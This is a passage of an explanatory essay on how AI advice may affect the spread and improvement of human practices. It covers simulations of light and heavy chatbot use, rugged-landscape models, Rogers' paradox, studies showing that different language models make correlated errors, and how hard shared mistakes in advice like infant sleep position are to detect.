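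Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they didn't need them in their climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, nets and sewn clothing. The exact formula also depends on the shape of the distribution. If learners' results followed an ordinary bell curve, the best result would rise more slowly as the population grew, so population size would matter less. Henrich got much the same pattern with one other distribution, the logistic.

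### What if AI makes people better but more alike?

Zhong and colleagues added AI to this model. They assumed that AI helps people reproduce a skill, which reduces *α*, but also makes their results more alike, which reduces *β*. They compared light users, who ask for suggestions and do most of the work themselves, with heavy users, who leave most of the work to the AI.

The table continues the example of 1,000 net-makers. The starting values are invented for illustration, but the percentage cuts come from Zhong and colleagues' first demonstration.

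| | No AI | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in shortfall (*α*) | none | 20% | 50% |
| Cut in spread (*β*) | none | 5% | 50% |
| Average learner, compared with the person copied | −6.42 | −5.05 | −3.21 |
| Best learner, compared with the person copied | +0.49 | +1.51 | +0.24 |

Heavy AI use gives the average learner by far the best immediate result. But the next generation copies the best learner, and the best heavy user does worse than the best light user or the best person without AI, because so few heavy users stray far from the average. If everyone starts from the same point, the average light user overtakes the average heavy user in the third generation, and people without AI overtake heavy users in the fifteenth.

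Zhong and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern. Each population began with 10% of people using AI, either lightly or heavily, and others could then take up the habit. Populations with heavy use did better at first, but those with light use overtook them after 18 generations, or several centuries if a generation means the time from parents to children.

The simulations also tested which way of using AI would spread. People met at random, compared skills and tended to adopt the habits of whoever was more skilled. Light use displaced working without AI, and heavy use then displaced light use, because everyone learns from the same best performer. In the example, a heavy user ends up 3.21 below that person on average and a light user 5.05 below, so heavy use looks better to anyone comparing the two. When a light user makes a breakthrough, heavy users can copy it in the next generation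 too. Light users therefore give up some skill to maintain variation that benefits everyone.

Dividing the population into groups changed which kind of AI use spread. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups: one without AI, one in which 10% were light users and one in which 10% were heavy users. People learned skills only within their own group but could adopt another group's way of using AI. In one simulation, 85% of encounters were within the group and the other 15% could be with anyone. Light use gradually spread to all three groups, because the group that began with it pulled ahead before heavy use could take over. When the researchers removed the boundaries, heavy use prevailed.

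In a further set of 100 runs, light use prevailed only when the boundaries between groups were strong, with more than about 90% of encounters taking place within the group. The design may also favour light use, because skills could not cross between groups. Real heavy users could copy a better fishing net from a neighbouring village without copying how that village uses AI. They would then catch up, and light use would lose the advantage that made it spread.

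### How much depends on the numbers?

The prediction that heavy use slows improvement depends on how much AI narrows the spread relative to how much it reduces the shortfall. In the net-making example, heavy use that halves the shortfall slows improvement only if it also cuts the spread by more than 47%. Zhong and colleagues assumed a cut of 50%, just above that threshold.

Nobody has measured how much AI use cuts the spread in a practice like net-making, and the nearest figures are for writing. In the experiment by Sourati and colleagues described earlier, AI rewriting reduced the variance of sentence complexity by 21% to 50%. The spread in Henrich's model is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so equivalent reductions would cut the spread by 11% to 29%. If heavy AI use cut the net-makers' spread by 29% and halved their shortfall, skill would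 rise by 1.79 per generation, faster than with light use or no AI. But this calculation assumes that AI would narrow variation in net-making as much as it narrowed variation in sentence complexity, which may not be true.

The assumptions about light use matter just as much. Zhong and colleagues assumed that light use cut the spread by 5% when they tracked skill over time, but by 40% or 50% when they studied groups. In the net-making example, a 40% cut would turn the light users' gain of 1.51 into a loss of 1.11. In one group demonstration, heavy use also reduced the shortfall no more than light use did, although the model assumes a larger reduction. The results therefore show what can happen for chosen values and don't predict what a particular chatbot will do.

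The number of learners also matters. The next table keeps the first example's values and changes only *N*.

| Learners | No AI | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.12 | −2.86 | −2.06 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −0.68 | −0.91 |
| 1,000 | +0.49 | +1.51 | +0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +8.07 | +3.70 |

*Change in skill per generation.*

With fewer than about 60 learners, heavy use of the AI is best, because the group is losing the skill anyway and heavy use slows the loss. Heavy use could therefore help preserve a craft that only a few old people still practise. A large population has more to lose from heavy use, because it has many more chances to produce an exceptional learner. Zhong and colleagues also found this in their simulations, although they state the opposite in one sentence of their supplement.

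The researchers who extended Henrich's model to include AI acknowledge that it lacks strong empirical validation. Others have often cited the original model but seldom tested it directly, and the effects of AI in the extended version are assumptions based on experiments with single tasks. The model also omits people who use AI to try things faster. If AI let people go through ten rounds of improvement in the time that one used to take, they might still progress faster each year despite improving less per round.

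### Landscapes with many peaks

Henrich's model gives each person a single level of skill, but many practices consist of several choices that affect one another. Suppose a family can choose an early or a late bedtime, and a long nap or no nap, and the four combinations have these invented scores:

| | Long nap | No nap |
|---|---|---|
| Late bedtime | 6 | 4 |
| Early bedtime | 3 | 8 |

A family with a late bedtime and a long nap scores 6. Changing only the bedtime lowers its score to 3, and changing only the nap lowers it to 4. A family that changes one thing at a time will therefore stay at 6 and never reach 8. Researchers picture such scores as heights on a landscape and call a combination like this one a *local peak*.

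*NK landscapes* extend the idea to many choices. Here *N* is the number of yes-or-no decisions, not the number of people. With 20 decisions there are 1,048,576 combinations. *K* is the number of other decisions that affect how much each decision contributes to the score, which is the average of all the contributions. When *K* is 0, each decision can be settled separately and there is one peak. As *K* rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more local peaks where people can get stuck.

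David Lazer and Allan Friedman used these landscapes to study communication in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated people either changed one decision at a time or copied a more successful neighbour. Communities that copied more often did better at first but worse in the end, because everyone gathered on the same peak before anyone had found a higher one. The student groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game stalled in a similar way.

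### Asking an AI instead of exploring

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) added an AI to this model. Each of their 100 simulated scientists had 20 decisions to make, such as which tools and methods to use. In each round, a scientist could do one of three things: copy a colleague, change one decision at random or ask the AI. The AI advised on four of the 20 decisions, and scientists followed its advice only if it raised their score.

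One version of the AI recommended the most successful scientist's four choices to everyone. A personalised version tried all 16 combinations of the four decisions and recommended the one that best fitted the user's other choices. Another simulation gave the personalised AI to only half of the scientists.

When the AI replaced exploration, uniform advice always led to the lowest scores. The leading scientist's choices were often worth copying early on, but later they usually clashed with a user's other 16 decisions, so the user rejected them and wasted a round. Personalised advice gave the best results when scientists asked for it in 25% of the rounds in which they would otherwise have explored. When they asked in 75%, it did well early but led to lower final scores than having no AI. By the later rounds, most scientists had made the best choices on the four decisions the AI could help with,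 but they kept asking about them instead of exploring the other 16.

The mixed community did best under this heavy use. Scientists with AI found large improvements early, those without it kept exploring, and each group copied the other's successes. The mixed community also did best when scientists asked the AI often but used it in place of copying rather than exploration. Real populations are mixed too, since many people still don't use chatbots. But the advantage would disappear if nearly everyone facing the same problem asked an AI, as new parents may soon do.

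Heavy use of the personalised AI did help on a much more rugged landscape, with *K* at 10 instead of 5. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because small changes taught the scientists less there, so the AI's wider search stayed useful for longer.

### When does uniform advice help?

Uniform advice works better when a problem separates into parts. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), an AI could advise on 10 of 20 decisions, and the researchers varied how strongly those 10 depended on the other 10. They ran the simulation 1,000 times under each set of conditions.

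Separability here is the share of dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depended on itself and nine others. At a separability of 0.6, about six of these ten were in the same half and four in the other. At 1, all ten were in the same half, so each half could be solved on its own.

Besides uniform advice, the researchers tested two remedies for homogenisation that others had proposed. Randomised advice consisted of the choices of a scientist picked at random from the top tenth. Personalised advice was the single change that would help the user most.

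| Type of advice | When the halves depend heavily on each other | When the halves are fully separate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No benefit, and harm with heavy use | Benefit, mainly with light to moderate use |
| Randomised | No benefit, and harm with heavy use | Benefit, even with heavy use |
| Personalised | Substantial benefit | Smaller benefit |

*Effect on final scores, compared with a community without AI.*

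Uniform advice helped reliably only when separability was about 0.8 or higher. It reduced diversity in every case, by 25% on average, as measured by how many decisions scientists differed on during the search. Diversity fell most on separable problems, where scores often improved. There, scientists were becoming alike because they were adopting something better, so a fall in variation is not by itself evidence of harm.

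Randomised advice failed on tangled problems because it still ignored the user's circumstances. In the bedtime example, the families scoring 8 have an early bedtime. If the AI recommends their bedtime but doesn't mention that they gave up naps, a family with a long nap drops from 6 to 3. Choosing at random among successful families doesn't solve this if all of them have given up naps.

Personalised advice avoids that mismatch. At low levels of use, it also left scientists about as varied as they were without AI, and sometimes slightly more varied, because people with different starting points received different recommendations. To check whether the better fit explained the results, the researchers tested another AI. Like the uniform AI, it copied all ten choices from a colleague, but it picked the colleague whose choices best suited the user. It did much better than the uniform AI.

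Personalisation helped less when the halves were fully separate. Two scientists who had made the same choices in the AI's half then always got the same advice, however different their other decisions were. The AI's advice also no longer helped them with the other half. Communities did better if they focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

The benefit of uniform advice also depended on how much people could explore without it. Scientists who could explore only five decisions kept a small advantage from the advice. Those who could explore 15 improved faster at first but often ended up worse off than they would have been without AI. Similarly, a shared adviser might help new parents with no experienced relatives nearby but add little in a community that already experiments a lot.

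This is another reason uniform advice seems to suit retirement saving better than infant sleep. A baby's best bedtime depends on naps, working hours and who shares the room, while details such as when the family eats dinner matter little to the choice of savings fund. This is an inference from the model, because the simulations covered neither decision.

The model probably understates the harm of bad advice about practices whose effects appear slowly. The simulated scientists immediately see whether a recommendation raises their score and reject it if it doesn't, so they lose only one round to bad advice. Fazelpour and colleagues note that real researchers may not discover a mistake until much later. The simulation also gave the personalised AI full information about each user's decisions and the results of every change it considered. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did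 only slightly worse, but it still had far more information than a chatbot has about a parent who has typed two sentences.

### One AI, or several?

Like these models, the main simulation in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) contains a single AI. It starts from a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. People in a changing world can investigate for themselves what works, which takes effort and sometimes fails, or copy someone else without that effort. Copying does better than investigating as long as most people investigate, so it spreads. Fewer people then investigate, and the copied information becomes out of date. In the end copying is no better than investigating, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

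Collins and colleagues simulated a population with a free AI that learned from everyone and knew as much as the average person. In the long run, average success stayed at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as when everyone investigated alone. Making the AI more reliable or relatively cheaper to consult didn't raise average success.

This prediction is milder than a slowdown, for two reasons. Knowledge in the simulation doesn't build up over generations, so there is no progress to slow. And people who copy outdated behaviour survive less often, so the habit of copying stops spreading once it no longer helps them survive. But if outdated advice on saving for old age did no visible harm for 40 years, people would have little reason to stop following it.

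*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) describes a version with three AI systems. One learned from people who had just copied others, one from people who had just investigated for themselves, and one from everybody. The population did much better when people had guidance on whom to learn from. Without it, Rogers' result returned, so having several advisers does not seem to be enough. People also have to consult the one that knows something they don't, which they may not do if they always use the same chatbot.

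### What changes if the AI gets better or explores?

Zhong and colleagues also kept the AI's effects fixed for 18 generations, although real models improve, so their simulation can't predict what several generations of people will experience. If a better AI reduced the net-makers' shortfall by 70% instead of 50% and still halved the spread, heavy users would gain 1.64 per generation and overtake light users. Developers might also make their models' answers more varied.

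The most important assumption in these simulations is that the AI discovers nothing itself. Zhong and colleagues' AI only changes how well people learn from one another, the uniform AI passes on what the best person already does, and Collins and colleagues' AI has only the knowledge that people have. This assumption is increasingly unrealistic because AI systems now make discoveries of their own.

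*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* tests this with real people. Its 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. A learning program found the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks within five minutes, while people managed six networks in that time.

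The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw how well five players from the previous generation had scored and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine.

The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but later lost it. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it. About 30% to 50% of later players in the populations with machines could also describe the strategy in their own words, which means many were not just imitating moves.

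The machines first widened the range of strategies, then narrowed the range of people whom others learned from. In the populations that started with machines, every player in the last generation had learned from one, directly or through a chain of other players, and no human player from the first generation had any influence left. This did no harm here because the machines' strategy was the best one and players could see the scores, but a hidden fault in that strategy would have spread just as widely.

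An AI that explores changes some of the simulations' predictions more than others:

- **Improvement need not slow.** If the AI supplies better practices itself, progress no longer depends on an exceptional learner. But if light and heavy users benefit equally from its discoveries, light use keeps its advantage of 1.27 points per generation in the net-making example.
- **Rogers' result no longer holds.** If an AI could find the right behaviour 90% of the time by investigating the world itself, and everyone followed it, average success in Collins and colleagues' model would rise from 0.58 to about 0.84.
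- **Exploring part of a problem is not enough.** The personalised AI in O'Brien and colleagues' model already searched for itself, but on only four of 20 decisions, so heavy use still led to worse results than having no AI. An AI that could test all 20 would find the highest peak, and people would no longer need to explore.

To search a landscape, an AI needs to know the scores. The machine players got a score for every network, but an AI that advises on bedtimes has no such scores to learn from. It could learn from the records of families who handled bedtime differently, but a shared adviser tends to reduce that variation. Otherwise, someone would have to run a trial that lasted until the children grew up.

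## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Most of these simulations contain a single AI, but a parent who doubts ChatGPT's advice can ask Gemini the same question. This helps if the two chatbots tend to be wrong about different things, because they will disagree when one of them is mistaken, and the parent will know to look further. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they will often agree on a wrong answer, and the parent will only become more confident in it.

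### What is a second opinion worth?

*Error correlation* measures how strongly the mistakes of two advisers go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Researchers write it as *ρ*, the Greek letter rho. If two advisers are each wrong on a fraction *p* of yes-or-no questions, then:

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a more general version for advisers of unequal accuracy. Suppose each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and an answer they agree on has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If *ρ* is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, and an answer they agree on has a 6% chance of being wrong, which is not much better than the 10% the parent started with.

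For larger groups, researchers use the *effective number of advisers*, meaning the number of fully independent advisers that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the errors have a positive correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times as large, so the group does only as well as a smaller number of independent advisers. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked out in 1965 how much information a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another.

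| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | 1,000 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Effective number of advisers.*

People's errors are correlated too, so 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2 provide only about as much information as five people whose errors are independent. But three models with a correlation of 0.77 provide only about as much as 1.2 independent models, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above 1.3.

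The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Real groups of advisers rarely meet either condition, and one excellent adviser can be more useful than several poor ones whose errors are unrelated. The formula also doesn't account for constant error. If every chatbot recommends a bedtime that is half an hour too early, the average of their answers will also be half an hour too early.

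### How often do models agree on a wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. It covered more than 350 models and relied mainly on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

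More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. If both models came from the same company, that figure would be only two percentage points higher. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an underlying design mattered more than accuracy.

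Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer, which human candidates would tend to pick too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right:

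similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using 400 pairs with a known right answer. It tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, three Gemini models and five small models that anyone can download.

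| Models | Average accuracy | Average *ρ* | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The six leading models were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges. Mixing companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

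A high effective number doesn't make a group accurate, though. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number, but GPT, Claude and Grok still did better by themselves. By the formula for two advisers, an answer that two of those three agree on has about a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% for two of the small models. Leading models are wrong together less often because they make far fewer errors overall, but when one is wrong, another is more likely to be wrong too.

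Gorbett and colleagues also found that using models from different companies offers little protection against shared mistakes. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using programs that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families, instead of the same one, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another kind of program.

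### Law exams and rough estimates

Legal questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability tended to answer more alike than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

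A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested fifteen small open models on 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7%, because its errors on repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.91, making the 30 answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

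Different models also erred on the same questions. The correlation between their average errors on each question was 0.83, although a few extreme quantities inflated that figure. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the variation in a typical model's average errors. Removing it still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between models.

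When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their answers became 93% less spread out, but the error they shared hardly changed. Similarly, someone who shows a chatbot another chatbot's answer and asks it to reconsider may get agreement without getting a more accurate answer.

### How often is every model wrong?

For a whole population, it also matters how often every available model fails at once, because then no chatbot gives anyone the right answer. The correlation between pairs doesn't settle this, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose that advisers A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of error:

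| Question | Who is wrong in the first pattern | Who is wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | nobody |

In both patterns, each adviser is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two advisers' errors is zero. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first pattern and on none in the second.

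Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems that were not multiple-choice. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Because the estimate is based on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Models that fail on the same problem can still give different wrong answers, and a user who compared them would then at least see that something was wrong.

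When every model misses a question, the question itself may be flawed. In the Colombian test, only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models. One referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models chose a specific option.

### Have shared errors spread to people?

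In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied AI models' forecasts of real events and looked for signs that the models' errors had affected people. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

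The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed likely gave almost the same figure, 0.78. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro puts the effective number of the three models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.18 for three models. The 1.3 figure is the limit as the number of models grows.

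Spiro looked for an influence on people in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. He compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models predicted, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the community was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, which could easily be chance.

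This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the true influence was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The second forecast could also date from only two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have relied on it. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. They therefore had little reason to defer to a chatbot, while someone with less expertise, such as a new parent, might have much more.

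Spiro then asked where the models' bias came from. He divided questions into five topics, such as health and technology, and calculated how far people and models overestimated the chances of events in each. On questions from before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, people and models both overestimated by 25 points. Since people couldn't have learned this bias from ChatGPT, Spiro concludes that models inherited it from what people had written. The similarity disappeared in later questions, but according to a statistical test, that change could easily be due to chance.

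The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A correlation across five topics can arise by chance, and the early technology figure is based on 16 questions. People and models were also forecasting the same events, so if fewer inventions succeeded than anyone could reasonably have expected, both would appear to have overestimated, even if neither had learned from the other.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found that language models' errors correlate with people's errors in forecasting and social science. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. If models do inherit people's errors, checking a chatbot's advice with a neighbour may help less than it seems to.

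### Are the questions simply hard?

The models' errors might be correlated because some questions mislead almost everyone, just as two doctors who trained at different schools might both fail to recognise a very rare disease. If so, replacing the models with independent advisers would help less than the correlations suggest.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the best case for this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, giving each model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, and checked whether models still agreed more than those abilities and difficulties would predict. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

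However, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model shares a false belief about a disease, a question about that disease will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the shared error that researchers want to find. They demonstrated this problem by analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common but seemed almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added models from other companies. They conclude that the first leaderboard can't settle the matter. On the second, models clustered by developer rather than by subject or accuracy, which suggests that some of their similarity is real.

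Other studies measured difficulty independently of the models they were testing, and it explained much less:

- **Disagreement between people.** Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, making them worth 2.2 independent judges. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each question, would by itself have produced a correlation of only 0.06.
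- **Errors by weaker models.** Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how the small open models had done. Allowing for it left the correlation between the leading models unchanged at about 0.47 on one set of questions and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

These measures could miss questions that are easy for people or weak models but hard for leading ones. Still, they suggest that ordinary difficulty accounts for a small part of the correlation on those tasks.

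Unpredictability probably accounts for much more of Spiro's 0.77. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Events on Metaculus are partly unpredictable in the same way. If the community's remaining error came entirely from surprises that nobody could have foreseen, those surprises alone would give the models' errors a correlation of about 0.5, even if their mistakes were otherwise unrelated. To reach 0.77, the models' own mistakes would also need a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would make the three models worth about 1.5 independent advisers instead of 1.2. Even on this rough estimate, the models lack most of the independence that three separate advisers could have.

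It also makes Spiro's comparison with people unfair. He cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that figure comes from a 2014 paper, not from these questions. People forecasting the same Metaculus events would have been surprised by the same outcomes, so their correlation would probably have been higher.

Kohli makes a closer comparison, using the same three sets of questions for people and models. People had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, and the models had 2.2 to 2.5. But the "right" answer to each question was whatever most of the 100 people had chosen, so the scoring would hide mistakes that most people made but not those that most models made. People are probably more independent than models on this task, but by less than these figures suggest.

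If two chatbots fail on the same questions, the second one agreeing with the first is weak evidence that the answer is right, whether the questions are hard or the models share a false belief. The cause does affect what would help, because a different kind of adviser can correct a false belief that only the models hold, but a question that is hard for everyone needs better evidence.

### From test questions to advice

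Researchers can calculate these correlations only for questions with known answers. Nobody has a known answer for what bedtime suits a particular child, so nobody can measure how often two chatbots are both wrong about it. The similar tone of models' personal advice, described earlier, doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, because similar advice can be right.

Test results may understate how often models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues and most of the others had models choose from fixed options, but people asking for advice usually get a written answer. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, a much higher rate than with options. With a few options and dozens of models, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck. Developers can also find and correct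 mistakes on questions with known answers more easily than mistakes whose effects take years to appear.

In other ways, the tests may overstate how often models make the same mistakes. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, but a parent's question doesn't come with a list of wrong answers. Exam answers are also marked right or wrong, while advice can be slightly off without doing harm, such as a bedtime that is 20 minutes too early.

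Kim and colleagues simulated hiring, which is closer to a real decision. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same set of real résumés, then interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But when one model underrated a good candidate, the next firm's model would often have made the same mistake.

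There is strong evidence that different models make the same mistakes on exams and similar tests, but only indirect evidence that they do so when giving advice. Even so, agreement between two chatbots is poor evidence that their advice is right. To measure shared errors in advice about infant sleep, or other practices whose results are slow to appear, researchers would need to know the right answers or have a way to find shared errors without them.

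## Would anyone notice a mistake that everyone shares?

If a chatbot gives everyone a bad bread recipe, the loaves don't rise and people complain. Harm from advice on health or money is harder to see, because the same bad outcomes also happen to people who did something else. Finding out whether the advice made those outcomes more common requires comparing people who followed it with people who didn't, which is impossible if everyone followed it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smokers who got it would differ from those who didn't only in how susceptible they were.

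### How many people have to ignore the advice?

Suppose 100,000 babies are born in a country each year, and every adviser recommends the same way of laying them down to sleep. Among babies whose parents follow the advice, 3 in 1,000 die in their sleep, compared with 1 in 1,000 among the others.

| Parents who ignore the advice | Deaths among babies whose parents follow it | Deaths among the other babies | Deaths among the other babies if their risk were also 3 in 1,000 |
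|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| 20% | 240 | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 297 | 1 | 3 |
| None | 300 | – | – |

*Expected deaths in one year.*

If half the parents ignore the advice, 150 babies die each year among those who follow it and 50 among those who don't, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 1% ignore it, researchers can expect one death in that group, where equal risk would give three. But even if the two practices were equally dangerous, a group that small would have one death or none in about one year out of five, so researchers couldn't conclude from one year's figures that the advice was harmful. If every parent follows the advice, 300 babies die each year and nobody has a reason to think that 200 of them could have lived.

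A small comparison group can still reveal a shared mistake if researchers wait. Over five years, the 1% would have about 5 deaths, compared with 15 if their risk were the same as everyone else's. Chance alone would produce so few only about once in 350 times. Real comparison groups are also often larger than 1%. Doctors in rich countries have told parents for decades to lay babies on their backs, yet *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that a fifth of American mothers use another position. In the Netherlands, the share of babies sleeping on their backs fell from 92% in 2010–11 to 83% in 2017, according to *Renewed Attention Needed for Prevention of Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy* (Kanits, L'Hoir and colleagues, 2021). If chatbots persuade parents no better than doctors do, many families won't follow their advice.

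But those families may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose the parents who ignore the advice are poorer and smoke more, so their babies have three times the usual risk in any position. Their babies would then die at a rate of 3 in 1,000 without the harmful practice, the same rate as babies whose parents follow the advice. The statistics would not show the harm, even if half of all parents ignored the advice.

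Parents could not detect the harm by watching their neighbours either. Of every 1,000 families that followed the advice, 997 would see nothing wrong with it. A mother who knew twenty other families would probably not know one that had lost a baby, so payoff-biased copying would not help her. When a harm is this rare, variation between families can reveal it only if someone counts the cases.

### Laying babies on their fronts

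For more than thirty years, many experts advised parents in many rich countries to put babies to sleep on their fronts. This position greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, in which an apparently healthy baby dies and doctors cannot explain why, even after an autopsy.

Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced advice on how babies should sleep through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain. Until the mid-1950s, almost all favoured the back or side. Between 1954 and 1988, a substantial share favoured the front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock later explained the change by saying that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head.

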